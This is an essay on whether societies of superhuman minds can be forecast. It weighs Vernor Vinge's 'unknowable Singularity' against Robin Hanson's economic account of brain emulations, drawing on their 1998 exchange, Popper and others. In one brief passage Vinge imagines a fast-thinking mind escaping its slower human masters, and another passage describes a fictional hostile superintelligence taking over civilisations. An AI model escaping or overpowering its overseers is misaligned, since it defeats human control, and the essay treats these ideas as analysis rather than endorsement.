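# Can societies of minds beyond the human level be forecast?

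## What is in dispute, and the terms it uses

Since the 1980s, writers on technology have disagreed about whether anyone can forecast a society whose members think better than humans do. One side holds that nobody can, because such minds will drive events once they exist, and people living before then cannot work out what those minds will do or what their world will be like. The other side holds that forecasts become gradually less reliable the further ahead they look, as they always have, and that ordinary social science still partly applies to such a society.

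Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, made the claim of unknowability famous. The idea began with his difficulty writing stories about minds greater than ours. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, defended the gradual view and later used standard economics to describe a society of copied human brains.

The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, because Vinge's claim has a mild form and a strong form. In a 1998 reply to critics, he gave the mild form, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He thought this very credible, but his intuition still favoured the strong form, that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson found little to object to in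 the mild form. The dispute is therefore over the strong form, and over how much less a forecaster could predict if progress became "less understandable".

### The minds in question

Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) used "the Singularity" for the point at which technology creates minds more intelligent than humans and "our old models must be discarded". He suggested it might begin when researchers adjust some parameters in a machine whose earlier versions were all inert and find, to their surprise, that the new one is awake. He also listed other routes: computer networks together with their users, very close links between a person and a machine, and biological improvement of the human intellect. His definition links the creation of superhuman minds to the failure of older models, but someone can accept that such minds will be created and still doubt that the older models would fail.

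An emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. If engineers could scan a tax lawyer's brain and run the resulting model, it would read a client's papers and give the same advice as the lawyer. An emulation society is an economy in which emulations do most of the work.

"Digital mind" is a wider term that covers any mind running on a computer, whether engineers copied it from a brain or built it from scratch. The emulated lawyer is a digital mind, and so is Vinge's machine that wakes up after the tweaking, which has no human original. The term applies regardless of ability, so a digital mind could be duller than most people. A superhuman mind also need not be digital, since it could belong to a biologically improved human.

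Vinge also split superhuman minds into two kinds. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster. His example is a person locked at home, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out.

Strong superhumanity is a mind better than a human's in kind. Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what this would be like, but illustrated the idea by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He suggested that pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and that self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem. Such a mind might split into forty to work on forty parts of a large engineering job, then merge again with forty sets of memories.

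By these definitions, an emulated lawyer running at a million times human speed is only weakly superhuman. Vinge and Hanson were often thinking of different populations. Hanson's emulations are, at least to begin with, human minds, some of them very fast, whereas Vinge believed that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity come from thinking about strong superhumanity. But if copying and merging selves are marks of strong superhumanity, then emulations already partly qualify, since anyone with the file and the hardware could copy them.

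### The 1998 exchange

Much of the argument between Hanson and Vinge dates from a discussion that Hanson organised. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explained that people often discussed the idea but ranged too widely to examine any one part of it critically. He invited 34 people, including himself, to comment on it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. An open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

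The thirteen were Gregory Benford, Nick Bostrom, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson, Peter McCluskey, Max More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Others were invited but did not write, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, and the statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper described an "intelligence explosion". Without Varian and De Long, Hanson seems to have been the only academic economist among the commentators, and he also edited the discussion. He marked at least one of his posts as written in his "participant hat".

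The commentators were also not a fair sample of informed opinion in the 1990s. Vinge remarked that in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted whether anyone could make an artificial mind equal to a human one. These commentators mostly didn't raise that doubt and instead disputed his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. This is useful here because that claim bears directly on whether forecasting is possible. But because the sample was skewed, their broad agreement on what engineers will one day build is poor evidence that engineers will build it.

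After getting Vinge to soften "unknowable", Hanson decided that the central issue was now timing. He argued that most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of progress could produce superhuman minds and a world we find very hard to envision, while Vinge was suggesting that this could happen within decades, with the transformation taking only a few years. That is a serious objection, but it concerns the speed of change, which is a separate question from whether anyone can foresee what comes after it. The word "singularity" makes the two questions easy to confuse.

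### What "singularity" runs together

Bostrom, a philosopher, pulled the word apart in his comment, one of eight that More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprinted. He found three ideas in it:

- Verticality: a point in time at which technology develops extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what we can deduce directly from physics.

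Bostrom read Vinge as believing all three, and asked whether, if Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability failed, we should say that there was no singularity or that Vinge was mistaken about its nature. The answer depends only on how we define "singularity", but the outcome is a real possibility, and roughly the one Hanson defends. The other combinations make sense too. For example, superhuman minds might arrive slowly, over a century, which would be Superintelligence without Verticality.

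In his reply, Vinge called Verticality only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence and denied that anything need become infinite. He confirmed that the prediction horizon was part of what he had meant. He had borrowed "singularity" from general relativity and mathematics, where it marks a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. Taken strictly, the metaphor doesn't fully support his strong claim, because somebody who had the more complicated description could describe the place. To conclude that it is "unknowable", Vinge has to add that people on this side of the Singularity could neither find that description nor follow it. Some years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) again used a comparative, saying that what comes beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

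Broderick, an Australian writer who preferred to call the event "the Spike", reported a different division, made by Sandberg. In the transcension, people augment themselves or move into computers and become something more than human, completely different and unknowable. The inflexion point is the place on an S-shaped curve of progress where growth starts to slow. The prediction horizon, which Sandberg also called the wall, is the date after which we cannot predict or understand much of what is going on, because it has become too strange. Broderick noted that the horizon looks somewhat like the transcension but is a side effect of our ignorance. Because it depends on the observer, a horizon could exist even if the people beyond it found their lives quite ordinary.

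The one item that clearly appears on both Bostrom's list and Sandberg's is unpredictability, or the prediction horizon. This is also where Vinge and Hanson disagree. Speed, an eventual slowdown and the mere existence of superhuman minds are all relevant to whether societies of such minds can be forecast, but they don't settle it.

Later writers continued to use "singularity" for incompatible ideas. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted its uses into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. The strong version of Accelerating Change holds that technology follows smooth curves and is therefore fairly predictable, which is nearly the opposite of what Vinge meant. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defined the term without mentioning prediction, as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent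 one.

"Prediction horizon" has a technical use as well, and it differs from Vinge's. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed the mathematical models behind the various meanings. In one of them, supply and demand set price and quantity in turn, round after round, and for some supply and demand curves the sequence becomes chaotic: a small error about the starting state grows exponentially. If the error grows at rate λ from a starting size δ, and Δ is the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays useful for a time

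T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If the error doubles every year, a forecast that starts 1 per cent out is 64 per cent out after six years. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely adds only another 3.3 years before the error reaches the same size. Better data therefore extends this kind of horizon slowly, but better data about the present would do little to extend Vinge's horizon, because the obstacle there is the minds that will be acting later.

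This also limits what counts as evidence. Much of the literature on the singularity consists of curves fitted to population, output or computing power. In the version of the review that More and Vita-More reprinted, Sandberg judged that such data can probably neither support nor dispute a prediction horizon. He was also unsurprised that few models of future predictability exist, since experts are usually weak at long-range forecasting even without a singularity. That weakness is a problem for Hanson's side too, because a forecast of an emulation society might fail for the same ordinary reasons that forecasts of human societies fail.

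### Five things "forecast" can mean

The other ambiguous term is "forecast". One example is what someone today might say about a coastal city in 2100 with no superhuman minds in it.

The simplest kind of forecast gives a date for an event, such as "the city will open a second airport in 2060." Vinge made a forecast of this kind about the Singularity when he wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. This was not inconsistent of him, because predicting when the Singularity will come doesn't require knowing what will follow it.

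A more cautious forecaster gives a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that the city will have more inhabitants in 2100 than it has now. If the city is smaller in 2100, that does not refute the forecast. Testing whether the forecaster knows anything requires scoring many such forecasts together. A complete prediction horizon would then be a point in time beyond which nobody's probabilities are more accurate than those of a person who knows nothing.

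Another kind of forecast is conditional, such as "if the sea rises two metres and nobody builds a barrier, the old harbour will be under water." A person can be 95 per cent sure of this and still put the chance of the condition at 5 per cent, in which case the chance of both the condition and the flood is 0.95 × 0.05, a little under 5 per cent. The possibility that the sea won't rise is no objection to the forecast, though it may be a reason to spend one's time on something else. Hanson's account of an emulation society is a conditional forecast. He describes what would follow if emulations came to do most of the work, and to show that he is wrong, a critic has to challenge the steps from that assumption to the results.

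Some forecasts only exclude possibilities. Whatever else happens by 2100, no resident of the city will talk with a friend on Mars without a delay of at least three minutes each way, because light takes that long even when the planets are closest. We learn very little about the city from this forecast, but it is safe. Bostrom's definition of Unpredictability makes an exception for what we can deduce from physics, so even someone who firmly believes in the horizon can accept such forecasts. The open question is whether anything outside physics excludes possibilities as firmly.

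Finally, someone might claim to know what living in the city would feel like, including what its people find funny or shameful and what an ordinary morning is like there. This kind of knowledge is surprisingly independent of the other four. A demographer in 1900 could have forecast a city's population in 2000 exactly without any idea of what it would be like to grow up there with television. Economists can mostly do without such knowledge, but novelists need it, and Vinge thought science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to reach the limit of what could be forecast.

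## Vinge's case that the world after superhuman minds cannot be described

### The story Campbell turned down

In 1962, during his last year of high school, Vinge planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. Scientists in the story would try the link on chimpanzees first. In his notes to *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalled describing the plot to his younger sister, who thought everything except the chimpanzee sounded "pretty dull". He decided to start with the chimpanzee's story and write the important one, with the human hero, after the first had made him famous.

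*Analog*, a science-fiction magazine, published the chimpanzee's story as "Bookworm, Run!" in March 1966. Norman, the chimpanzee, thinks with the help of a powerful, distant computer. Because that computer is still connected to the US government's central archive, he can also recall everything in the archive, including military secrets. He escapes from an underground base in Michigan and deduces that the Soviets have a spy ring nearby, which the authorities had overlooked. Soldiers catch him largely because he runs too far from his computer and can no longer think coherently. The general in charge wants to stop anyone from linking a human to a computer, since we "can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". The general then learns that the Soviets have linked a dog to a computer and that one of their leaders plans to be linked next. The story ends with the world about to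 become "unimaginably different".

Vinge never wrote the sequel. He once tried "something similar", and the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, sent back a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a 2005 entry on the website zhurnaly.com, gives a different version, in which Campbell answers a proposal for a story with "You can't write that story. I can't write that story. Nobody can!" Vinge's version is more trustworthy because he received the letter, although he published it decades later. He quoted only the opening, so Campbell's reasons are unclear. The zhurnaly entry suggests that Campbell may only have meant "You can't sell that story", which is hard to rule out because all-powerful characters tend to ruin plots, regardless of what anyone can know about them.

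Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or write about them while they are children or in disguise. Campbell had used disguise in his story "The Idealists". Vinge added that a superman could be senile, as in one episode of the television comedy *Quark*. These devices all spare the author from showing a superhuman mind at full strength.

### From the story to the Singularity

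Vinge came to think that the trouble lay in the future itself and that better writing wouldn't fix it. He wrote that a straightforward extrapolation of one technology had left him "precipitated over an abyss", and he thought writers would face the same problem whenever they considered the creation of minds greater than ours. In a 2003 interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he first used the word "singularity" for this in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

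Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in a short piece for *Omni* magazine. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* later listed it as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He concluded that a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, so that the world remains intelligible. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* quotes both the prediction and this conclusion in its entry for "Singularity".

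The same entry quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge gave a more exact reason. He said that soon after machines matched human intelligence, the "creative impetus would not be from us", and what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He contrasted this with a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had apparently thought that technical progress alone could become so advanced that nobody would know what came next. Vinge thought the fundamental cause would be technology creating something smarter than a human.

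In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their fantasies millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable quite soon. Even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to a posthuman age. Vinge expected people in other creative fields to face the same problem, and he had already heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects when technology could make any sight commonplace.

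Writers' feelings are weak evidence about the future, but the essay also argues from evolution. Animals can adapt and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works. In effect, a species tests a new design by building it and seeing whether it survives. People can test ideas in their heads. Someone who wonders whether the ice on a river will hold can imagine falling through and turn back. Vinge wrote that this ability lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He argued that machines able to run such simulations much faster still would take us as far from the human past as we are from the lower animals. They would also help create even more intelligent minds more quickly, so developments people had expected in a million years might arrive within a century.

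So far this argument is only about pace. A future that arrives quickly could still be describable, just as a film played at a thousand times its normal speed keeps the same plot.

Vinge's own example of the dog also counts against relying on speed. If speed alone would never give a dog a human insight, running what-ifs faster does not turn one kind of mind into another. The natural way to repair the comparison with evolution is to say that our ancestors gained a new ability, to work through things that had not happened, and that the speed came from this ability. Superhuman machines would then have to gain some further ability that we lack as completely as a dog lacks ours. Vinge thought they would, but he admitted that for what happens a month or two after the Singularity, "I have only analogies to point to".

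Vinge was more specific about how the boundaries of minds might change. Parts of a self could be copied and merged, and they would communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech or writing. He argued that the new era would not fit our frame of good and evil, which assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only low-bandwidth links between them. I think this is the best-developed step in his case, because it identifies an assumption in the old models and explains how that assumption would fail.

 

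But a model with one false assumption may still be useful for some purposes, and people can try to replace the assumption. Vinge himself began to do this when he suggested that future rules might distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

Vinge also thought that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because within a few thousand years it would only be repeating its old thoughts, so immortal minds would have to grow. He expected plenty of work for minds at the human level, often as parts of larger minds, and some so single-minded that they would be put in a mental hospital today. These claims may be wrong, but they are conditional forecasts about life beyond the wall, and Vinge gave reasons for them, which he could not have done if the wall were completely opaque.

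Vinge varied in how strongly he stated the claim. In 1995 he told *Wired* that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point", a passage included in Elon University's collection of predictions. In his 1998 replies to Hanson's commentators he made the milder claim that progress would become less understandable, and in the 2001 interview he hedged with "in some sense". Yet in 2003 he told Blaschke that the world after superhuman minds was "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before them.

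### What "unwritable" can mean

Campbell's verdict could mean that an author cannot portray a mind smarter than their own, that readers could not follow such a mind, or that nobody can know anything about the world it lives in. Vinge's case supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

Vinge's case is strongest on whether fiction can portray superhuman minds, though authors can still do so to some extent. In "Bookworm, Run!", Norman realises "without any specific reason" that the Soviets are stronger than they seem. Vinge could give Norman this hunch because he had invented the spies and knew where they were. Detective novelists do much the same when they choose the murderer first and then let the detective find the clues. An author can also spend a month on a reply that a character makes in a second, which makes it possible to portray a weakly superhuman mind.

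No author can supply an idea that no human could have had. A novelist can write that the machine found a beautiful new theory of matter, but cannot put the theory on the page. This almost follows from the definition of strong superhumanity, since a person who wrote out the theory would show that a human could reach it.

Readers might still understand the theory if the machine explained it, just as plenty of people can follow a proof they would never have found. Vinge needs his comparison with animals to get from "we could not think of it" to "we could not follow it". In the 2001 notes he wrote that a bright fellow like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but that such extrapolation is forever beyond a dog. If superhumans are as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, no explanation would help. But that comparison is a premise of Vinge's case, and the difficulty of writing the story doesn't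 help establish it.

The claim that nobody could know anything about the superhumans' world has the least support. A bookkeeper at Los Alamos in 1944 who understood none of the physics, and could not have written a page of the scientists' reasoning, could still have made a fair estimate of how much water and electricity the town would need the next year.

Vinge could fairly reply that the bookkeeper knew a lot about physicists because they had ordinary human needs, such as bathing. We have no such common ground with a strongly superhuman mind, and it might change its own needs. The reply has force, but it shows that Vinge's argument also needs the premise that everything worth knowing about a society depends on the particular thoughts of its cleverest members. That premise is plausible for a society's inventions and strategies, but much less so for how much energy it uses or how long its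 messages take to cross a continent.

The dog is also a poor comparison here. A dog cannot foresee television, but it cannot foresee how dogs will live in fifty years either. It may fail because it cannot make long-range forecasts about anything. People can make such forecasts, so the dog's failure is weak evidence about whether people could forecast the affairs of minds superior to their own.

Fiction also needs characters whose fate readers care about, which forecasting does not. Vinge told Blaschke that writers bring in devices to hold superhumans back "so you can still have a story about human-size characters". A forecaster who can estimate how much energy superhumans would use has learned something about them, even if no one could write a good novel from it.

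### How Vinge kept writing

Vinge liked Olaf Stapledon's novels, which cover enormous stretches of time, and he wanted to write about interstellar empires. By his own argument, such empires would probably come after the human era. "That's sad", he told Blaschke, "since the present-day audience and I are not post-human." One way round the problem was to imagine a disaster that knocked civilisation back to a level he could describe.

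Vinge left the superhumans out of *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* says that this novel and its predecessor, *The Peace War*, deal with the problem by splitting up the world in time. They do this with the "bobble", a bubble inside which time stops. People who were in bobbles when the rest of humanity vanished come out to an empty Earth, where one of them, a detective, investigates a murder. The characters disagree about what happened to everyone else. Some suspect a Singularity, but nobody returns to confirm it.

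The people who entered bobbles last, closest to the disappearance, own the most advanced equipment, which the others find hard to match or understand. The approach to the event is therefore gradual, although the event itself is hidden. This is fiction and proves nothing about history, but it shows that Vinge could imagine a world becoming steadily harder to follow before it became impossible to follow.

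*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) instead limits where superhumans can exist. According to The Alexandrian's review, Vinge divides the galaxy into Zones with different natural limits on thought and technology. In the Unthinking Depths, near the core, human-level thought is impossible, and a crew that flew there would be reduced to the level of animals. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where minds can reach roughly human level and nothing travels faster than light. Further out, the Beyond allows faster-than-light travel and some superhuman intelligence. Past the Beyond is the Transcend, where a Singularity is possible and civilisations arriving from the upper Beyond reach one almost automatically.

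Vinge called the Zones "a very tunable restriction on progress". They work like a conditional forecast, in that he fixes how capable minds can be in a region and then works out what trade, war and travel would be like there. One of the book's main forces is still a superhuman mind, the hostile Blight, which human researchers awaken in the Transcend. Readers learn about it mostly from its effects, such as the civilisations it takes over, and can understand the threat without knowing how it thinks. *Reason*, introducing an interview with Vinge, observed that both this novel and *Marooned in Realtime* treat the Singularity obliquely, through human stories.

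Vinge also wrote about a future in which the Singularity never comes. In his 2005 talk, Vinge proposed, half as a joke, that the best possible effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If S stands for software and H for hardware, then

S = k log H,

where k is a constant. Under this rule, going from hardware a thousand times better than some baseline to hardware a million times better would only double the effectiveness of the software. Large software projects would fail, and programmers thousands of years from now would still be digging through old code. He had used such a future in the novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), and he returned to the possibility in a 2007 talk.

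These devices are limited evidence about forecasting. They show what Vinge thought he needed to keep a story intelligible, but he would have needed something like them anyway to let human characters affect the outcome. Some writers did portray the transition. In the same 2005 talk, Vinge listed Charles Stross's *Accelerando* as a portrayal of a Singularity that takes years, and Greg Bear's "Blood Music" as a portrayal of one that happens very quickly. Nobody can check whether either portrayal is right, but that is a problem for predictions in general and has little to do with whether a writer can produce them.

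### Whether an unpredictable future is anything new

The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected that unpredictability is not unique to the Singularity. He argued that if a singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, then the stock market is always one, and so are most aspects of the weather. Futurists also have a bad record. When someone replied that people at least know in general what the world will be like, Szabo asked how many people in the 1440s had imagined a society in which most people could read. He said that great and unexpected changes have happened for a very long time without being singularities in any meaningful sense.

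The market is a useful comparison, but it doesn't quite show what Szabo wanted it to. Nobody can reliably say whether a share will rise tomorrow, but investors know a good deal about how widely prices tend to swing, and they know that large crashes happen more often than a bell curve implies. If the world after the Singularity were unpredictable only in the way the market is, a forecaster could still say quite a lot about it. The comparison therefore weakens the strong claim of unknowability more than the idea that something unusual is coming.

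Vinge answered that this change differs in kind from earlier ones. In 2005 he compared it to the printing press, agriculture and fire, and then to the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, which he thought was perhaps the closest analogy. In notes for a talk at a conference on applied AI, Vinge (2010) asked whether people had learned any more about what the world would be like after the Singularity, and answered "no". He wrote that the Singularity differs from the Industrial Revolution and the development of agriculture because "the intelligence of the top players afterwards would be beyond us". He thought the run-up to the Singularity was a more tractable question.

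This is a real difference. The market is hard to predict partly because so many investors are about as clever as the forecaster and have already acted on the same information. In Vinge's case, the forecaster faces minds far better than their own. But a new cause of unpredictability doesn't necessarily produce more of it. To show that the world after the Singularity would be less predictable than the 2020s were to someone in the 1440s, Vinge would have to compare how much a forecaster could get right in each case, and he never did.

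Vinge also changed his analogy in the 2010 notes. He still considered the rise of humans the most recent parallel, but he now thought that the Cambrian Explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago, might be more like what was happening. That took millions of years, and he thought that the coming era could see as much variety in decades. The comparison gives a different reason for doubt, which is that even if we could understand any one of the new minds, there might be too many kinds to predict which would flourish. Vinge asked whether the first arrivals would block the others, and what the unit of natural selection would be.

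A biologist or an economist would recognise those questions, and Vinge went on to offer an answer to a related one. He argued that superhuman minds should welcome the continued presence of ordinary humans after the Singularity, because disasters can happen to anybody and humans are "the all-purpose backup". The argument assumes that superhuman minds will want to survive and will insure themselves against accidents. It may well be too hopeful, but it is ordinary reasoning about interests, and it appears in the same notes as his "no".

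### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had already argued for a limit on forecasting that needs no superhuman minds at all. His target was what he called historicism, the belief that laws or patterns in history allow us to predict its course. He counted Marx among its leading figures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he first published *The Poverty of Historicism* as a series of articles in 1944 and 1945, and the revised book came out in 1957. In a preface to the book he set out his argument in five steps:

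1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history that does for history what theoretical physics does for nature.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited resources. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and managing land. McDonough's other example is Marx, whose books added to human knowledge. Capitalists could read in them about the weaknesses of capitalism and change their practices to avoid a revolution.

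The argument depends almost entirely on the second step. Popper defended it briefly by saying that, if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could fully describe next year's discovery would already have made it. Popper accepted that this was not a strict proof, but said that he had one elsewhere, which he published in *The Open Universe* (1982). *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as saying that this proof shows that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

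*Popper and the Course of History*, published by Mises Wire, objects that the short defence is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later and do not know now, so nobody can have any of it now. The article compares him to a professor who tells his class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The students can't object to the logic, but it gives them no reason to think that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that later generations will probably learn a great deal that we don't expect, but this is a reasonable inference from the past, whereas Popper claimed to prove his conclusion by logic.

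People can also know that they will discover something without knowing what they will find. In 1990 biologists planned to have the sequence of the human genome within about fifteen years and could estimate the cost, though none of them knew the sequence. They could forecast fairly well when knowledge would grow and what it would be about, which is often enough to predict its effects on society.

Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence it. He said it still allows social predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and gave economic theories as an example. McDonough thinks an economist who knew the state of an economy precisely might predict with fair confidence how a specified tax cut would affect growth over the next year, but not over the next fifty years.

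Popper's limit therefore applies to any society that learns, including ours, and it tightens as the society learns faster. If superhuman minds made discoveries at the pace Vinge expected, forecasts that depend on the state of knowledge would go out of date much sooner. This supports Vinge's milder claim, since it makes the future less predictable by degrees. It does not support a barrier to prediction that only humans face, because if Popper's proof works for every predictor, superhuman minds could not predict their own discoveries either.

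The proof also leaves open whether one predictor can foresee another's results. A superhuman mind might work out what human scientists will discover next, even though the scientists cannot. Vinge's argument concerns the opposite case, in which a weaker mind tries to predict a stronger one, so it still depends on his claim about the gap in intelligence.

Conditional forecasts are the least vulnerable to Popper's argument. A forecaster can assume that a particular technology is widely used and not yet replaced by a better one, then ask what wages, cities or families would be like. New knowledge could cut that period short, perhaps to a year or two, but this would not make the forecast false about the period itself.

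## Hanson's case that economics can describe a society of emulations

In the 1998 exchange, Hanson denied that a wall blocks our view of the future. He wrote that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He conceded to Vinge that he expected uploaded, sped-up and self-modifying minds in the next century, and that they might make the future somewhat harder to foresee. But he rejected the conclusion that it would be "completely unknowable", partly because he thought human understanding was general enough to cover minds unlike our own, and partly because Vinge himself kept speculating about life after the Singularity.

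Hanson had used the fog image four years earlier, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He began by saying how hard it is to tell what space travel or nanotechnology would do to ordinary lives, because so much else may change first. But he presented uploads, his name at the time for emulations, as an exception. He compared them to the crack of dawn, and to a sight on the horizon that is clearer than the ground in between.

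Hanson's claim is bolder than the gradual view. He thinks the change to a world run by copied minds would be large enough to determine many features of the society after it, more or less regardless of what came before. If forecasts simply get worse with distance, such a world should instead be among the hardest to describe.

### Superintelligences that have to buy things

In the 1998 exchange, Max More, a philosopher who helped found the Extropian movement, gave a reason to expect some continuity. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that someone would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that strong superhumanity would follow quickly, and doubted even more that it would remake the world within days or weeks. He argued that very fast human-level minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. A superintelligence that wanted to change the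 world would need money and the help of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He also pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines.

A superintelligence that designed a better battery in an afternoon, for example, would still have to buy lithium, rent a factory and find customers. But dealing with slower people causes less delay as fast minds multiply. More himself said that the effect depends on how many superintelligences there are and how far they outperform everyone else. If nearly all the suppliers, workers and customers are fast, only physical processes still cause delays. Hanson argued in 1994 that an upload would at first gain little by running much faster than its co-workers, because the extra hardware would not be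 worth its cost. Once uploads made up more of the economy, whole communities of them could adopt a higher speed together.

So More's argument is a better guide to what kind of world it would be than to the eventual pace of change. Minds that have to buy, hire and borrow produce prices, wages and interest rates, which economists have theories about. This assumes there are many such minds, because a single superintelligence that owned everything would have nobody to trade with.

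### How Hanson builds the forecast

Hanson thought that technologists writing about the future usually combined reasonable physics with "laughable economic assumptions", while economists who looked more than a few years ahead usually ignored particular technologies and discussed the economy as a whole. He wanted to work out the economics of one specific technology of the kind found in science fiction. He did this at greatest length in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an emulation society.

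Hanson begins by assuming that engineers can make and run emulations cheaply enough to compete with human workers, and that nobody has yet built another kind of machine that does the same work for less. The engineers would not need to know how the brain thinks. In 1994 he compared the job to moving a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if they understand the language it is written in. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of small parts such as synapses and brain cells. The engineers would need a good model of how each kind of part responds to signals, and a record of how one person's parts connect.

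Hanson then holds human psychology fixed, because an emulation behaves as the scanned person would and engineers who barely understand the brain cannot redesign it much. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he expected emulations to fall in love, gossip, argue, make art and commit crimes. What psychologists and economists know about people should therefore apply to emulations, at least at first. Critics dispute how far this goes, and the economist Bryan Caplan complained in Econlib (2016) that Hanson's book did not reason rigorously from its own premise.

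Hanson then applies theories from physics and economics that most specialists in the relevant field accept. In his 1994 article, for example, he used ordinary engineering estimates to reach a bizarre picture. He supposed that running a brain at normal speed takes 10^15 instructions per second and the same number of bits of fast memory, and he used published designs for tiny mechanical computers. A human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could then hold its own brain, move about 260 times faster than ours and use about 16 watts. The speed follows from the height, since an adult is about 260 times taller and a smaller body can move proportionally faster. Using 16 watts would make so small a body glow in air, so Hanson suggested that such people might live underwater to keep cool.

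When a question has several possible answers, Hanson picks the most likely one and treats it as settled. This produces one detailed scenario instead of thousands of branching ones, but it also makes the whole scenario very unlikely to be right. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson about the book, Fitch cited Hanson's odds of less than one in a thousand that the forecast is completely accurate.

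Even with those odds, most of the individual claims could be true. Suppose a forecast consists of 66 independent claims, each with a 90 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.9^66, or just under one in a thousand, but on average nine in ten of them will be true. Many of Hanson's claims are not independent, however, because he derives some from others. If a conclusion depends on ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only about 35 per cent. His early conclusions, such as those about wages, are therefore considerably more trustworthy than his later ones about manners or family life.

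### What he concludes

In *The Age of Em*, employers and investors mostly copy the few people whose emulations work best, so most emulations descend from fewer than a thousand humans. The copies of one person form a "clan". A typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain and spends most of its waking time at work, for pay close to the cost of running it. Emulations live in a few very dense cities because a fast mind notices even short delays in communication. Many copies do a single task and then end or retire to a slower speed. Ordinary humans can no longer compete for most jobs, so they live on their investments, if they have any.

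Much of this was already in the 1994 article, including the collapse in wages, the huge families of copies and the advice to save. The 2008 article explained more clearly why emulations would change the economy so abruptly. Hanson asked readers to imagine tasks as a landscape, with those that humans do best on high ground and those that machines do best under the sea. As machines improve, the water rises. People lose the flooded tasks, but the tasks still above water may become more valuable. The mass-produced car, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands, and raised the pay of machinists and car designers.

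Hanson argued that workers' gains from machines had so far generally outweighed their losses. Emulations would be different because they could do nearly everything about as well as a human, so a small fall in their cost would make them cheaper than people for most of the remaining human work at once. He thought a large economic change had to come from labour, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Manufacturing made up less than a tenth of the US economy, so even very advanced nanotechnology would matter less.

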